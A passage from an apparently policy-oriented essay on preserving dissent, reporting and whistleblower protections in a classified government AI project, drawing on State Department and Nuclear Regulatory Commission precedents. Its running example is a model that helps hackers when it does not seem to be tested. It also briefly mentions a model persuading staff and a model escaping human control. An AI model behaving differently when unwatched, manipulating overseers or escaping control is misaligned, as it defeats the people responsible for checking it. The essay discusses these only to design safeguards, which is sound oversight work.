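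If they are right, the risk of theft is a reason to guard several labs well, not to merge them or classify most of their findings. Kokotajlo thinks a lab could publish its reasons for believing a model is safe without giving China much, because those arguments would not help China build models faster. He may be too optimistic about passages that describe how safeguards fail, though a lab could withhold them.

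### Who elected the researchers?

Suppose a president lawfully orders a military model, Congress pays for it, and both know its risks. Thirty researchers threaten to leave together unless the government cancels it. They are very hard to replace, so the threat might succeed. Yet they have no better claim to decide defence policy than any other thirty citizens, and they may know less than the officials do about the danger the model is meant to counter.

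This is a serious objection to relying on scarce labour as a check, and it grows stronger as the number of indispensable people shrinks. It does not oblige the researchers to stay, because a democracy can decide to build something without being entitled to any particular person's work. But declining to take part is different from using a joint threat to make sure that nobody else can.

The objection has less force against staff of a private lab. A researcher who stops her company from launching a chatbot overrules its managers and owners, whom nobody elected either. It also has less force when elected officials do not know the facts. Voters may accept that a president keeps military secrets, but neither they nor Congress chose a risk that managers hid from everyone.

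A duty to report illegality or danger avoids most of this difficulty, because it leaves the decision with the people entitled to make it. Woodruff, the weapons designer at Livermore, wanted officials to have an accurate account of the X-ray laser before they spent more money on it, but he did not claim a right to cancel it. The researcher with the hacking result could likewise insist that a responsible official read her memo, and then accept his decision to launch, unless the launch was unlawful.

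Reporting is harder to distinguish from vetoing when time is short. An employee who asks for a two-week delay so that a colleague can repeat her test is helping the official decide on better evidence, but if she demands that nobody launch until she is personally satisfied, she is claiming the decision for herself. Someone who calls every disagreement a danger could also turn the duty to report into a veto by filing one report after another. The legal phrase "substantial and specific danger" limits this by requiring more than a general dislike of the policy.

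Because of this distinction, losing some kinds of objection matters more than losing others. Reporting has the stronger democratic justification, and classification restricts it most, by limiting who may hear a report and what it may contain. Employees could still resign, but if they could not say why, the officials in charge would lose the employees' skills without learning anything about the danger.

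## Designs that could preserve internal checks

A government that classifies AI work can decide in advance who must hear a warning and how they must respond. Diplomats, nuclear regulators and financial regulators already have such arrangements, so there is some evidence of how often staff use them and what happens to those who do.

### Secret weights, open findings

Before the work began, officials could write a guide that classified only the model weights and a short list of training methods, and left test results and safety findings unclassified. The researcher who found that a model helps hackers when it does not seem to be under test could then show her memo to anyone at the lab, to her own lawyer and to California's attorney general.

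Some findings would need a middle category. The exact prompts that unlock the model's hacking skills would immediately help an attacker, but saying only that the safety tests understate the danger would not help much. People who find software flaws commonly give the maker about 90 days to fix them before publishing the details. A classification guide could set a similar limit, after which the prompts would become unclassified unless an official gave written reasons for keeping them secret.

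The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency that Congress created in 1988, keeps inspectors at secret nuclear weapons sites such as Los Alamos and publishes their reports. An inspector can describe a faulty fire-suppression system without revealing anything about a warhead. An AI model's weaknesses are harder to separate from its abilities, so officials would have to withhold more from reports on AI labs.

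Narrow classification would let rivals learn roughly what American models can do. But it would save time, because a researcher could look up most answers in the guide instead of waiting up to 30 days for an agency to rule on her memo. An intelligence agency writing the guide alone would probably list far more secrets than a group that included safety researchers.

### The Dissent Channel

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes safeguards for a project in which the US government has taken direct control of the most advanced AI development. She takes no position on whether the government should do this. She proposes, among other things, a dissent channel that would be open to contractors' staff as well as federal employees and would have to resolve the complaints it receives.

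According to *Stifling Dissent* (Van Schooten and Schwellenbach, 2020), that duty matters because some agencies' channels exist only to tell leaders about a disagreement. Others, mostly in technical agencies, require someone to investigate it and reach a conclusion.

The State Department's Dissent Channel is of the weaker kind. In November 1970 more than 50 diplomats signed a letter opposing the invasion of Cambodia. When it leaked, Richard Nixon called a senior official in the middle of the night and demanded that he fire them all. Berndt and Holzer recount in *The State Department Dissent Channel* that the department kept them, and in 1972 set up the channel as a confidential route to senior leaders. Staff sent almost nine messages a year on average between 1972 and 2017, with a record 33 in 1977. By one count they sent only five in 1982, when many diplomats thought the Reagan administration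 did not want to hear from them. The department's planning staff normally reply within 30 to 60 working days, according to Unredacted's *2021 Documents in Review* (2021).

Berndt, a State Department historian, and Holzer, who used to oversee the Dissent Channel, say that its messages have prompted policy reviews and shifted timetables. Outsiders cannot check this because recent examples are still classified. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach, who wrote for POGO, found few public success stories, and many federal employees told them that such channels were a waste of time. Two messages did stir a wide public debate, one on Syria and one on Trump's first travel ban, but both had leaked, as the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017) notes. Leaking a classified AI finding in the same way would be a crime.

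### Differing professional opinions

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian nuclear power, comes closer to what Hastings-Woodhouse has in mind. An employee or contractor who disagrees with an established position can file a "differing professional opinion". Three reviewers, ideally experts from outside her chain of command, examine it, and she can appeal against the decision. A separate procedure, called non-concurrence, covers objections to drafts.

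Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) filed 28 differing professional opinions between 2004 and late 2014, and the agency decided 24 of them (NRC 2014). It then surveyed the 12 objectors who still worked there. All nine who replied said managers had heard their views, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision. The survey excluded anyone who had left, and the NRC did not report how many decisions had favored the objector.

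In 2013 Michael Peck, the NRC's former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, argued that its reactors should shut down until the owner showed they could withstand newly discovered earthquake faults. The NRC took more than a year to reject his view for good, and the plant kept running in the meantime.

A survey that seems to cover people who objected to drafts was much less favorable. About three quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work activities, and only 32% thought managers had fully considered their views, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). The agency's inspector general confirmed several of the complaints about reviews. A later internal study, released in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), concluded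 that fear of reprisal may keep staff quiet, but found no conclusive evidence that reprisal was pervasive.

The NRC blacked out that study's figures on objectors because so few people had filed that the numbers might have identified them. An AI project would have the same difficulty. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a surrogate to represent objectors before the panel so that they can stay anonymous, as the NRC's procedure allows. But if only six people in a compartment had seen the test result, managers could guess which of them had complained. The surrogate would also need a clearance and access to that compartment.

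Another of her proposals may protect the researcher better. It would require technical teams to report to the project's leaders and auditors at set intervals, whenever they increased computing power by a certain amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list. A researcher who reports a result because the rules require it does not have to declare herself an objector.

The other weakness of the NRC's procedure is that it is slow. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) collected more than 400 concerns about it and its sister procedure, and the agency's own records supported those about delay. Interviewees broadly agreed that the NRC would keep both procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal answer. A researcher trying to prevent a dangerous launch would also want a chance of changing the decision.

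In March 2026 the NRC cut its target for deciding a differing professional opinion from 135 business days to between 11 and 21, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Reviewers now work on nothing else until they finish, and a screening tool ranks each objection by its importance for safety. In two trials of the faster non-concurrence procedure, staff took an average of 7.5 business days. The screening could save time on trivial disputes or give managers a quick way to dismiss serious ones, and two trials are too few to show which. Even 11 business days would be too long for a researcher whose model launches in a week, unless the launch had to wait for the panel's decision.

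### Stopping a training run

Hastings-Woodhouse would let any technical employee halt a training run by asking a designated senior colleague to stop it. That colleague would stay away from the model while on duty so that the model could not persuade them to refuse. The employee might then have an hour to justify the pause to the project's safety monitors. If the monitors found the threat credible, the case would go within hours to a governing board and a senior official. Only the board could make the final decision to extend or end the pause.

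Toyota lets anyone on its production lines pull a cord to stop work when they suspect a fault. Halting a training run leaves far more expensive equipment idle, but developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they can usually resume where they left off.

A spy or an employee who wanted the project to fail could misuse this power. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges the risk of sabotage and would require senior approval for any pause longer than an hour. She also describes a more cautious version in which staff request a pause and safety monitors decide quickly. That might be too slow if a model could escape human control within hours, a scenario she calls speculative but hard to rule out, but it would be fast enough for a problem like the hidden hacking ability. Both versions give officials time to look at the evidence and leave the decision with them, which avoids most of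 the objection that unelected researchers would be dictating policy.

### A board that can say no

The board would consist of technical experts with legal authority from Congress. The technical team would need the board's approval before training a much larger model and again before first using it internally. The riskiest steps would require a supermajority vote. Before each stage, the team would present a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use.

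Such a board would require the researcher's managers to show that the model was safe, whereas a reporting channel requires her to show that it is dangerous. The managers could hardly make their case without explaining her result.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is a partial precedent. It has up to five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The Energy Department must give the board access to its facilities and respond to its recommendations, but it may reject them. Hastings-Woodhouse wants binding decisions, like those the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five commissioners can make on reactor safety.

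A board whose decisions were binding would slow the project at every stage and give more people access to its most closely held secrets. Its members would also have power over a programme that elected officials had approved. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit them to technical safety and leave strategy to the government. She admits that the line between the two is blurred, because fear of a rival can change how much risk seems acceptable. Experts disagree so widely about AI risk that a president could probably find qualified people who would approve almost anything.

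She would also widen the legal test for protected disclosures. A contractor's employee now has to point to a "substantial and specific danger". She suggests requiring only a "reasonable belief" that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. The researcher would no longer need facts held in other compartments to estimate the chance of an attack. But someone could sincerely believe that telling a newspaper would make a catastrophe less likely, so Congress would probably limit the test to disclosures to people who may lawfully receive the information.

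### An office for whistleblowers

A separate government office could receive complaints from the whole AI industry. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined 30 well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020, in fields that included intelligence and energy. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. Half first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83% had gone to an outsider by their last report. A secret project that ignored internal complaints would therefore risk leaks, and an outside office staffed by people with security clearances would give frustrated employees a lawful alternative.

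At least 90% of the whistleblowers understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing before they reported it. Few people in a compartmented project would know that much, so the office would have to accept partial reports and have the access needed to piece them together.

Beri and Baker chose their cases from lists of famous whistleblowers whose reports had succeeded, and they warn that the results may not apply to all whistleblowers. Only 13% of the sample sought anonymity, for example, but whistleblowers who stay anonymous are less likely to become famous. The study is a better guide to what whistleblowers go through than to what makes a report succeed.

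The two researchers recommend a well-staffed office that accepts anonymous tips, advises people who are unsure whether to report, and pays rewards. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays tipsters 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. It received about 24,980 tips in 2024, and critics say its team of 30 to 50 people cannot handle that many.

Secrecy would complicate both the rewards and the anonymity. A government does not normally fine its own project, so the office would need to pay fixed rewards. An employee could not send classified facts through an ordinary website, so she would need a terminal on the secret network. The project's security staff could see who had used it unless the office controlled the terminal and its logs.

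### Cleared lawyers and congressional staff

An employee would also need legal advice before she reported. Since 2015 the secret court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance has had a panel of cleared outside lawyers who can argue against the government. Lawyers for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay also obtained clearances and worked on classified material in a secure office near Washington. An AI project could keep a list of cleared lawyers and let any employee call one without asking her manager. The law would have to presume that the lawyer needs to know the facts of the complaint. Otherwise, the agency could approve the lawyer and still withhold those facts.

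Since 2021, each US senator has been able to have one personal aide cleared for the most restricted intelligence. A few cleared aides with technical training, working for the committees that oversee the project, might help an objector more, because members who are allowed to read a report on a model's hidden behaviour may not be able to judge it alone. Each additional lawyer or aide might leak, but a short standing list would add very few people to a project with hundreds of cleared staff.

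### Reassignment and hearings

A conscience clause would let an employee decline a kind of work and move to another task at the same pay. It would matter most in a single national project, where employees would have no rival lab to join. Federal law has since 1973 protected staff at federally funded medical institutions who refuse on religious or moral grounds to take part in abortions or sterilisations. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a rule protecting workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury. As Hastings-Woodhouse notes, such a right covers only the worker's own refusal and cannot halt a project.

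The project should tell the board how many people have asked to move and why, without naming them, so that managers cannot quietly replace objectors with willing colleagues. The clause should also forbid managers from describing a refusal as a sign of unreliability when officials review the employee's clearance.

Any hearing now takes place after an employee's access is cut. Holding it beforehand would protect staff who wanted to stay on the task. Someone outside the employee's chain of command could hear both sides within a few days, and in the meantime she could still read her own results but not copy them. Officials could cut access immediately if they had evidence of imminent theft, provided they held the hearing soon afterwards.

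The Supreme Court set a similar requirement for dismissals in *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), holding that public employees who can be fired only for cause must have a chance to respond before they lose their jobs. That reasoning does not extend to access because nobody has a right to a clearance, so Congress or the employment contract would have to provide the protection. A real spy would keep access for a few more days, but the ban on copying would limit the harm.

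### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to having independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The companies could interpret or withdraw these public promises as they chose. Both had previously commissioned outside groups, such as METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, to evaluate particular systems. Hastings-Woodhouse describes these evaluations as something of an external audit, although the testers did not call them that.

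An evaluator inside the lab could repeat the researcher's hacking test, so the researcher's managers could no longer say that nobody had confirmed the result. The researcher could also explain her worry to the evaluator, who would not depend on those managers for promotion. For this to work, the company would have to let staff speak to evaluators privately and let evaluators ask for records that managers had not selected.

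The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed its own inspectors at nuclear power plants, and it reassigns them after several years so that they do not grow too close to the people they inspect. The commission pays them, and the plant's owner cannot remove them. An evaluator whom a lab selects and pays is less secure, because the lab might not allow another evaluation after a damaging report.

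If the work were classified, the government would decide which evaluators received clearances and might review anything they wanted to publish. The evaluators would remain useful to an objector only if they could report their findings to someone outside the project, such as the board or a congressional committee.

### If the people in charge are hostile

Formal rights depend heavily on the people who administer them. State Department rules punish retaliation against users of the Dissent Channel, but Government Executive's *State Dept. employees praise Biden administration for encouraging dissent* (2023) quotes Berndt as saying that some secretaries of state have valued dissent less than others. In 2025, staff of USAID, the foreign aid agency, used the channel to oppose its dismantling. One signatory says the secretary of state publicly denied that their message existed. The Foreign Service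 Journal (2026) credits the message with prompting congressional inquiries, but the administration dismantled the agency anyway. A commentary in Lawfare argues that public firings and the withdrawal of a CIA expert's clearance have since closed off internal channels for national security staff.

Legal independence helps, but presidents have tested it. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the five commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Hanson said he had been given no cause. A president can also leave seats on a board empty until it has too few members to act.

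| Design | How well would it survive a hostile leadership? | When must it be settled? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow classification | Partly: officials could widen the guide, but could not recall published findings | Before, ideally by statute |
| Dissent panel and surrogate | Poorly, if the project's leaders choose them | Rules before, members soon after |
| Staff power to pause training | For a few hours | Before the first large training run |
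| Binding board | Fairly well, if Congress protects its members and fills its seats | Before |
| "Reasonable belief" test | Only as well as the body that enforces it | Before, by statute |
| Whistleblower office | Poorly under the president, better under Congress | Before |
| Cleared lawyers and aides | Partly, since the executive branch controls clearances | About a year before |
| Conscience clause | Fairly well, if it is in an enforceable contract | Before staff sign |
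| Hearing before access is cut | Partly, since officials could overuse the exception for theft | Before staff sign |
| Embedded evaluators | Poorly, if access is voluntary | Before, because they need clearances |

Congress could place the whistleblower office in the Government Accountability Office, its own auditing agency, whose head the president cannot fire. But the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an officer whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power, so the office could investigate and report on a launch but not stop it. Congress would have to choose between an office protected from the president and one that can give orders, or create both.

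Congress can also supervise a channel for objections that it does not run. After the NRC's study of reprisals, Congress required the agency by statute to report on its response, and the NRC produced its *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations*. Congress could similarly require an AI project to report every year how many people had objected, how long they had waited for an answer and how many had since lost access. These figures would not reveal any secrets about a model.

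Contractual protections are the most urgent for employees, because they will have much less to bargain with once they sign the government's secrecy agreement. Before a lab's work is classified, its researchers can still compare terms with colleagues, publish their objections to a draft and take jobs with competitors. The lab also needs them to apply for clearances and sign the agreement, and it cannot force them to do either.
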